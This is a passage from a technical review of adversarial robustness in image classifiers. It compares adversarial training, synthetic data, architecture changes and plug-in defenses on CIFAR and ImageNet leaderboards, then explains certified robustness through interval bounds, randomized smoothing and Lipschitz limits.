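| More computation | WideResNet-82-8 and 94-16 | 71.59% → 73.71% | 2.1 |

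These gains overlap, so we cannot add them up. Synthetic images can replace extra real ones, and most comparisons of network size also use one or the other. One sequence of leaderboard entries gives a different split of the 29.7-point total. Better training methods and larger networks, using only CIFAR-10 images, account for the first 13.1 points. Synthetic images and the longer training that went with them account for most of the next 13.6, and a larger training budget with better images accounts for most of the last 3.0. Changes to the network's design seem to matter less than any of these.

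The contribution of synthetic images is surprising because the generator that Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 was trained only on CIFAR-10. They specified the class of each image it generated, which gave the image a label. In their largest runs, four-fifths of each batch was synthetic.

This probably helps because it reduces robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the problem in a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD. Its robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and then dropped. Developers without extra data therefore have to stop early. Wang and colleagues report that images from the better generator eliminated the drop, so they could keep training for up to 2,400 epochs.

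A higher result has since appeared, but from a vision transformer, a non-convolutional network that splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy, though its detailed results give the robust accuracy as 74.94%. The team measured robust accuracy with its own AutoAttack run, and the network was not on RobustBench in April 2026.

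Much of the gain came from longer training. After 2,000 epochs on the same 50 million synthetic images, the large transformer had 72.17% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' WideResNet. The team then trained it for 10,000 epochs to reach its final result.

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic images while keeping everything else the same. A smaller transformer had 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when trained on real images alone, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the images were synthetic. The 17-point difference probably overstates the benefit, because the team did not stop training early and 1,000 epochs on the same 50,000 real images would encourage robust overfitting.

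### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues' best network reached 42.67%, and Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 44.07%.

On ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench had an average clean accuracy of 73.12% and an average robust accuracy of 46.69%. These scores are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet's larger images give an attacker many more pixel values to change, while the smaller budget limits how much each value can change.

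### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could raise the CIFAR-10 figure. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss under attack. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones.

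For high-quality images, the formula implies that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network and the dataset should each be about three times larger. By this standard, the previous record network was too large for its data, so the team could beat it with the same amount of computation and a network less than a third the size.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching the human level, which the team also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude can easily go wrong, and the data cover only WideResNets with one training method. The formula also includes a constant E, so it predicts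 a plateau whenever the fitted E is greater than zero. The useful conclusion is the narrower one that more of the same training is an impractical way to make large further gains.

The human figure comes from a small study of the 2,629 test images that the 73.71% network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify the altered versions. The three people got about 64% right on average. If people also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

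The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like something else.

Such an image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person would no longer give the original answer. The benchmark still counts it as a failure, so 100% is the wrong target at 8/255. When the team removed the 727 images from the test set, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rose to 96.46%.

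The corrected 79.49% may be too high. AutoAttack returned an invalid image in these 727 cases, but another change within the budget might have fooled the network while leaving the object recognisable, and nobody has searched for such changes. Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall, because the participants could still recognise the images in the other 1,902 failures, 72% of the total.

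A larger study could change these numbers. The participants knew the research, the pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people made mistakes on the unaltered versions too. The attack targeted one network, so which images became invalid depends on that network as well as on the budget. Removing the same 727 images when testing a different network might not be fair.

### What it costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than ten times. The larger networks and datasets multiply the computation further, but the trained network takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary network of the same size.

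Faster versions of adversarial training exist for small networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast method, a higher score than Mądry and colleagues got from a much larger network. Fast methods are prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks. Half of the runs failed this way until the researchers added a safeguard that monitors training. In their comparison, only a multi-step method that needs several times as much computation did better.

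Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' network design reached 95.2% on these images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so it made about 2.6 times as many mistakes. Papers that propose robust networks often leave out this comparison, so Bunzel calculated it for all 186 adversarially trained networks he took from RobustBench.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Compared with ordinary training on the same or a similar architecture | Compared with the best ordinary network |
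|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.6 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.5 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.5 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

The comparison by architecture is more informative for a developer, because the best ordinary networks may be far larger or have learned from far more images. Bunzel also lists a reference that should exclude networks trained on extra data, but its best scores are identical to the unrestricted ones on every dataset, so the filter may not have worked. The architecture comparison is also inexact for more than half of the CIFAR-10 networks, where he had to use a related design, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of a 70-16. The ImageNet matches are all exact, and the average robust network there makes about 46%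 more mistakes on ordinary photographs than its counterpart.

The loss in clean accuracy has become smaller at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison. But the robust network is larger and trained on 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, might be more accurate than the WideResNet-28-10, so the loss is probably greater than 1.1 points.

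Clean and robust accuracy can rise or fall together. Wu and colleagues found that raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both in their transformer. Extra data and better training have improved both over the years. The trade-off between them appears mainly when a developer adjusts β and keeps everything else fixed.

### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of permitted changes, and the network's robustness can fall quickly beyond that set. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at the perturbation budget used in training, 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. One network in Durgule's study also lost most of its robust accuracy when the budget doubled.

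An attack under a different norm can make changes that the network was not trained to resist. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the limit of 8/255, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. Training at 8/255 in ℓ∞ covers the small changes to every value but not the large change to one. Accuracy can fall sharply as a result, as it did for the top ℓ∞ network, which scored 9.1% in the ℓ1 test described earlier. The best ℓ2 scores, such as Wang and colleagues' 84.86% at a budget of 0.5, come from networks trained for that norm.

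Rotations and colour shifts usually lie far outside these budgets, although people hardly notice them. Brightening a picture by a tenth of the full range changes every value by about 25/255, three times the limit. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full 255/255. Zhang and colleagues treat rotations, shifts and deformations as a separate kind of attack and leave them out of their experiments. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore doesn't measure how well a network handles such changes.

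Mądry and colleagues' objective works for any set of permitted changes, so a developer could also train against rotations or changes bounded by a second norm. Training would then need an attack that searches the larger set well, and the developer would still have to know in advance which changes to include, even though real attackers can choose others.

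## Have changes to the convolutional architecture made networks more robust?

Better architectures have made adversarially trained convolutional networks more robust, by 6 to 9 percentage points on ImageNet and by at most 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the gain almost disappears for the largest networks with the most training data. Several components that seemed to make a finished network more robust gave no gain under a stronger attack.

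### Four changes that help

Most networks in this field are residual networks, which are built from blocks that each add their output to their input. The blocks are grouped into stages, and from one stage to the next the image representation shrinks and the number of channels (filter outputs) grows. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) argues that researchers had studied only a handful of basic designs. It found that many block improvements developed for ordinary training also help with adversarial training, some after minor changes.

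In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how individual architectural changes affected robustness on ImageNet, starting from ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network with about 26 million weights. They trained every variant with the same fast form of adversarial training and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. The unmodified network had 30.59% robust accuracy.

One change concerns the shape of the network. With a fixed number of weights, a designer can build many narrow blocks or fewer wide ones. Peng and colleagues describe the balance by a ratio:

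ratio = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ Wᵢ/Dᵢ, for stages i = 1 to n − 1

The width-to-depth ratio is the number of channels in a stage divided by its number of blocks, averaged over the first three stages. ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in those stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so its ratio is (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32. The team trained randomly drawn designs and found that the best tenth at every attack budget had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Their rebuilt ResNet-50, which has 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels, has a ratio of 9 and gained 3.28 points.

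The formula leaves out the last stage because earlier work found that making that stage smaller improves robustness. That work explained the effect in terms of the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. The preferred range for the other stages was found empirically and has no equally clear explanation.

Researchers have also changed the stem, the first layers of the network, which shrink the image before the main stages. ResNet-50 halves the height and width twice in quick succession. Vision transformers and some newer convolutional networks instead cut the image into separate patches. Peng and colleagues tested 4×4 patches with increasing overlap. Robust accuracy rose from 31.68% with no overlap to 33.20% when each patch started one pixel after the last. A convolutional stem that postpones the second halving did about as well, at 33.08%.

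Squeeze-and-excitation blocks let a network adjust the strength of each channel for each image. A block averages each channel to a single number, passes these numbers through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight. The first layer of the small network divides the number of values by a reduction ratio r, so 64 channels become 16 values when r = 4 and two when r = 32. With r = 4, the blocks added 2.05 points on ImageNet.

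*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that plain squeeze-and-excitation blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suspected that the paper's reduction ratio of r = 16 caused this. Their CIFAR-10 tests don't support that explanation, since the blocks still improved robustness by 0.51 points at r = 16 and reduced it only at r = 32 and above. Something else in the training or the design must explain the disagreement.

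The last change replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, with SiLU. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU multiplies each value by a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. When an input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of SiLU rises only from 0.45 to 0.55. Adversarial training uses gradients to construct its attacks, and a gradient that changes gradually stays accurate over a longer step. SiLU alone added 3.48 points. Versions with extra learnable parameters did no better.

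The benefit of smooth activations also depends on how weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, is applied. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found no advantage over ReLU when weight decay also acted on the parameters that rescale each channel. Peng and colleagues exempt those parameters, which they regard as the correct implementation.

The table shows the four changes added one after another.

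| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + deeper, narrower stages | 25.8 million | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + convolutional stem with postponed halving and more channels | 25.9 million | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation, r = 4 | 26.2 million | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 26.2 million | 62.02% | 39.65% |

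The team trained each version three times, and results varied between runs by far less than the gains. The stem adds only about one point here, although postponing the halving added 2.49 by itself, so the benefits of the changes partly overlap. Clean accuracy also rose, unlike when β is raised in TRADES.

### From ImageNet to the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking

Ten steps of PGD after fast training is a weak test, so Peng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with full adversarial training and AutoAttack. The redesigned ResNet-50 reached 44.14% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.96% for the original. It also beat an ordinary network with nearly five times as many weights (42.00%). Redesigning two larger networks raised their accuracy by 6.48 and 6.94 points. The team chose its designs using the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images it later tested them on. This favours the designs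 slightly, but with so many images it can't account for gains of this size.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the redesigned network had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack in all 27 comparisons. The gains were smaller and varied more, as these CIFAR-10 results show.

| Network | Training | Ordinary design | Redesigned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
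| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | PGD adversarial training | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Some of the larger gains depend on comparison with a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues had reached 63.96% with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and a million synthetic images, 2.3 points more than the ordinary network in the third row. The redesign improves on their result by 1.15 points, rather than the 3.45 points it gains over the network in the third row. Differences in training could explain the gap between the two ordinary networks. If they do, training matters about twice as much here as the design.

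The last row compares two networks that RobustBench ranked fourth and fifth in April 2026. They are the most closely matched pair near the top of the leaderboard, with similar sizes and 50 million synthetic images used for each. The redesigned network, RaWideResNet-70-16, leads by 38 test images out of 10,000. That lead would exceed twice its standard error only if there were fewer than about 360 images that one network got right and the other got wrong. Each figure also comes from a single trained network. The 0.38-point lead could therefore be due to chance.

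The small gain has two plausible explanations. More data may let an ordinary network learn what the better design would otherwise supply. The ordinary network may also have already had a smooth activation function, which would leave less to improve. The name "WideResNet" specifies only depth and width, so it doesn't rule this out.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* presents its networks as more compact than earlier ones. Its leaderboard entry has 65.79% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 65.87% of a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 that also used extra data, so the main benefit at that level seems to be the smaller size. Networks designed by automated search haven't clearly done better. AdvRush, a network produced by one such search, reached 52.08% with TRADES and 33 million weights, while a redesigned WideResNet reached 51.71% with 27 million.

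### Components whose gains disappeared

MeanSparse promised a much cheaper improvement, because a developer can add it to a finished network in minutes without retraining. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reasoned that small variations around a channel's average say little about what the picture shows but still give an attacker something to exploit. Their method measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training set. It then changes every value a that enters an activation function:

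output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and output = a otherwise

With μ = 0, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, a value of 0.15 becomes 0 and a value of 0.25 stays as it is. If the values follow a normal distribution, the operator sets about 16% of them to 0. Its slope is zero there, so it blocks gradients as the rounding layer described earlier does.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and offer two tests to show that it also brings real robustness. In one, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 57.37% to 60.30% under Square Attack, which does not use gradients. But Square Attack is weak against adversarially trained networks, and a flat band can also hamper it, because the attack keeps only random changes that raise the loss.

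The other test was an adaptive attack on the same ResNet-18. It used 50 steps of gradient ascent with an added penalty for changing any value that MeanSparse would flatten. With α = 0.2, the penalty lowered robust accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the original network's 51.56%. But as the rounding example shows, an attacker gains by pushing a value step by step until it leaves the flat band, and the penalty discourages those steps. The attack also did not replace the missing slope.

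When an attack uses BPDA to replace the MeanSparse operator with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass, the robustness gain disappears in all three MeanSparse entries on RobustBench's CIFAR leaderboards, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. The table also includes SODEF, a stability-based defense whose gain disappeared when it was tested with transferred adversarial examples.

| Added component | Network it was added to | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, stronger attack | Real change in points |
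|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse | RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | −0.41 |
| SODEF | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | −2.36 |

The two smallest losses are too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but no entry shows a benefit. Amini and colleagues also reported gains of 2.56 points on ImageNet and 2.31 points against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Those gains were also measured with AutoAttack, so they deserve little weight without a BPDA result.

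The way a developer chooses α makes the problem worse. The developer tries a range of values and keeps the one with the highest measured robustness among those that leave clean accuracy nearly unchanged. If the attack used to measure robustness can't get past the flat band, this search will favour the value that hampers that attack most.

SODEF replaces part of the network with a neural ODE block, which uses the network's internal values z as the starting point of a differential equation, dz/dt = f(z). Training shapes the equation so that values near a stable point move towards it. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −(z − z*), a deviation from the stable point z* shrinks to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its original size after five units of time. The effect of a small change to the image should therefore fade.

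The same shrinking reduces the gradient an attacker sees to 0.7% of its former size. The shrinking also doesn't stop an attacker who can push the values far enough to settle at another class's stable point. The network without the block still has usable gradients, which probably explains why adversarial examples made on it worked so well. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 92.23% to 93.73% with the block, so the block seems to have traded some robustness for that gain.

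Combining two networks can improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the leading single network has 75.22% and 42.66%. It therefore makes about a third fewer mistakes on ordinary images, while its robust accuracy is less than a percentage point lower. Its inventors measured that robust accuracy with their own adaptive version of AutoAttack. Combining networks doesn't guarantee robustness, as the multi-resolution ensemble's drop from 62% to 4% showed.

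### A biological front end and a plug-in from 2026

VOneNet, from 2020, replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the brain's cortex to process images. The model uses filters that respond to edges at different angles and adds random noise to their outputs to imitate nerve cells. Its inventors ran their own white-box attacks on it. The noise makes VOneNet a randomized defense, which RobustBench's rules exclude, so neither CIFAR ranking has a score for it. A convincing test would average gradients over many random draws of the noise and measure the network with the noise switched off, since DiffPure lost much of its robustness without fresh noise.

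Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a small module called A3 that developers add before adversarial training. It usually sits after the last block of the network. A learned mask divides the channels into two groups, and the module computes

f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁)

where s₁ is the total size of all the channel values and s₂ the total for the masked channels. It multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 500, then f is 0.90, so the masked channels shrink to a tenth of their size and the others to nine-tenths.

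During training, the module also produces an amplified version, which multiplies the same two groups by 1 + f and 2 − f. An added loss term penalises the network whenever the shrunken version does worse on an adversarial image than the amplified version. Another term pulls the class scores for adversarial images towards those for clean images and away from those of the amplified version. After training, the network uses only the shrunken version.

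The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, A3 raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 9.54 points under 20 steps of PGD, but only 3.00 points under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off, which helps explain the difference.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
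| Adversarial training only | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds 7.10 points under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack, so while it is on, it mostly makes ordinary PGD less effective. The other 2.44 points of the AutoAttack gain remain when the module is off, so they come from the changed training and look more like real robustness.

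To check for gradient masking, the team tested whether more attack steps and larger budgets lowered accuracy, which they did, and whether Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, which it was. MeanSparse would also pass the Square Attack check, and none of the three checks is an attack designed for the module. A simple attack of that kind would make adversarial examples with the module switched off and then try them with it on, the method that exposed SODEF's weakness. If A3 still uses random draws to form its mask after training, a tester would also have to average over them.

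The paper is more useful as an outside test of two older plug-in modules, CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, which suppress channels they identify as not robust. Gonçalves and colleagues found that both modules lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations of dataset, network and training method, although both raised accuracy under PGD in many of them. The team had some incentive to find rival modules weak, but it used their official code and recommended settings.

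The best A3 result on CIFAR-10 is 51.69%, for a WideResNet-34-10. This is well below the 58.04% that better adversarial training has reached with the same basic design and no extra data. The module might still improve that stronger network, but gains over a weak baseline often shrink when the baseline is better.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks depends largely on how each is trained, and training both with identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with several features taken from transformers, including the patch stem. Swin-T and XCiT-S12 are transformers of similar size. The table gives Peng and colleagues' ImageNet figures, all at a budget of 4/255.

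| Network | Weights | One fast recipe for all, PGD | Adversarial training suited to the design, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 30.43% | 34.96% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 million | 39.65% | 44.14% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 10.51% | 41.60% |
| Swin-T | 28 million | 18.49% | – |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | – | 41.78% |

ConvNeXt-T barely learned the task with the fast recipe, reaching a clean accuracy of 21.35%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the recipe's optimizer, learning rate and image alterations, which differ from those transformer designers normally use. With training that suited it, ConvNeXt-T was more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 and about as robust as the transformer.

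The redesigned convolutional networks scored 1.0 to 2.4 points higher on robust accuracy than XCiT transformers with about the same number of weights, across three sizes. The transformers scored 0.3 to 2.2 points higher on clean accuracy, although Peng and colleagues claim the opposite for two of the three sizes. The team took the transformer results from other papers, so differences in training could easily explain gaps this small.

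On CIFAR-10, the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is much less equal. A redesigned WideResNet-34-12 reached 65.71% and the largest XCiT, a transformer, reached 57.58%, but only the WideResNet was trained on a million synthetic images. An ordinary WideResNet-34-12 trained on the same images reached 62.83%. The new design therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the 8.1-point lead, and the rest combines the effects of data, training and the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer.

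When the data are equal, the order can reverse. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat Wang and colleagues' WideResNet by 1.5 points with the same synthetic images. On ImageNet, a large Swin transformer ranked second on RobustBench at the time of Amini and colleagues' paper, and a large ConvNeXt from the same study as the Swin ranked fourth. In Amini and colleagues' tests, the ConvNeXt kept 60.28% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, compared with 52.24% for the redesigned WideResNet, though these two differ in training as well as design. Good training has put both transformers and convolutional networks near the top, and no comparison here shows a large advantage for either.

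### How much of the progress comes from architecture?

The best robust accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 has risen by 29.7 points since 2017. In Peng and colleagues' tests, changing the architecture while keeping the network roughly the same size gained 0.3 to 3.5 points, or 1% to 12% of that rise. Near the top of the ranking, the measured gain from such changes is 0.38 points, or about 1% of the rise. The record-holder is still a WideResNet, an architecture from 2016.

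Architecture matters more on ImageNet, where redesigned networks gained more than 6 points at every size tested. One likely reason is that standard ImageNet networks shrink the image early, which networks for 32×32 pictures don't need to do. Another is that none of the networks in these comparisons were trained on tens of millions of synthetic images, so they had not reached the point where extra data replaces good design. A better design is worth having for a developer with a limited budget, even if its advantage later fades, because adversarial training is expensive and a smaller network costs less to train and run.

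## What can a proof of robustness settle?

A proof can settle whether any change within a stated budget alters a network's answer on a particular image. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no such change alters the answer. If the proofs are valid, the network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy measured under attack.

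Even a thorough attack can miss an adversarial example. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small convolutional network on a picture of a handwritten eight. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no adversarial example, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

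Exhaustive methods quickly become too slow as networks grow, so most certificates come from conservative approximations. These may fail to certify an image that is robust, but they should never certify one that isn't.

### Carrying intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every pixel value with the range of values that an attacker could give it, then works out the range of every later value in the network. For a convolution or any other linear layer with weights W and offsets b, a program tracks the midpoint μ and half-width r of each range:

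μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| · r

Interval bound propagation applies an activation function such as ReLU to both ends of the range. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as classifying two images.

An example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It outputs "cat" if m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Without an attack, m is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the output is "cat".

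| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| m according to IBP | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| m in reality | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05, the lowest possible m is above zero, which proves that the answer stays "cat". At ε = 0.1, IBP can't rule out "dog", although no permitted change produces it. IBP combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these can't occur together because the first needs x₁ = 0.5 and the second needs x₁ = 0.7. In this example, IBP proves robustness only for budgets below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

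This looseness grows from layer to layer, so IBP can prove very little about most ordinarily trained networks. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to suit the method by adding a loss on the worst scores the intervals allow and gradually raising the budget from zero. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a slower, more exact solver then proved that the network classified 32.04% of test images correctly and robustly, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier method. They also certified a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, but for only 6.13% of the images at a budget of 1/255.

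### A proof and an attack on the same network

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which combines these fast intervals with a tighter method that encloses each activation function between straight lines. For a five-layer convolutional network trained this way, RobustBench lists both a proven score and a score under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

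| Measure | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 44.73% |
| Correct under AutoAttack | 32.64% |
| Proven correct for every permitted change | 32.24% |

The two robust figures differ by only 40 images out of 10,000, so further attacks within this budget could lower the network's score by at most 0.4 percentage points and would be nearly pointless. For the adversarially trained network at the top of the leaderboard, 73.71% is only an upper bound, and nobody has published a useful lower bound.

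The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy, since the certified network misclassifies more than half of unaltered images. A new attack would have to lower the leading network's accuracy under attack by more than 41 points before the certified network became the more robust of the two. New attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks have usually lowered theirs by only a few points. A developer who wants the fewest successful attacks at this budget should probably choose the network without a proof.

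### Randomized smoothing

Bounds on every layer become loose or expensive in large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided looking inside the network at all. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the class with the most votes. If that class would win at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, no change smaller than

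R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof asks how badly the vote could go if an attacker shifts the image by δ. Among all networks that give the winning class a share p around the original image, the worst one has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share after the shift is

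Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a shift of 0.5 leaves the winning class with at least 91% of the vote. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at a shift of 1.16, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

p has to be a statistical lower bound because it is impossible to count the votes of infinitely many noisy copies. The main experiments used 100 copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. To support p = 0.99, the winner needs about 99,100 of those 100,000 votes. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ.

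An ℓ2 radius of 1.163 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 5.35/255, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by c makes an ℓ2 change of c√3072, or about 55.4c. Covering the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the winning class would have to get at least 99.975% of the vote. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. However, the classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The system then often gives no answer instead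 of a wrong one. This may not help an attacker who wants to get past an automatic filter, but it is enough for one who wants to put the system out of action.

Denoised smoothing uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. Cleaner copies should make the votes more consistent and the certified radius larger, but the diffusion model has to run on every copy. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined. DiffPure, described earlier, has no such guarantee because it has no vote count from which to calculate a radius.

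### Networks with a limited slope

A third kind of certificate needs neither intervals nor votes, only a known limit on how fast the network's scores can change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant L mentioned in the previous section. In a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified ℓ2 radius as

R = (z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (√2 · L)

where z_y is the winning score. The √2 is there because the attacker can lower one score while raising another. A single run of the network supplies everything except L, which the developer works out once.

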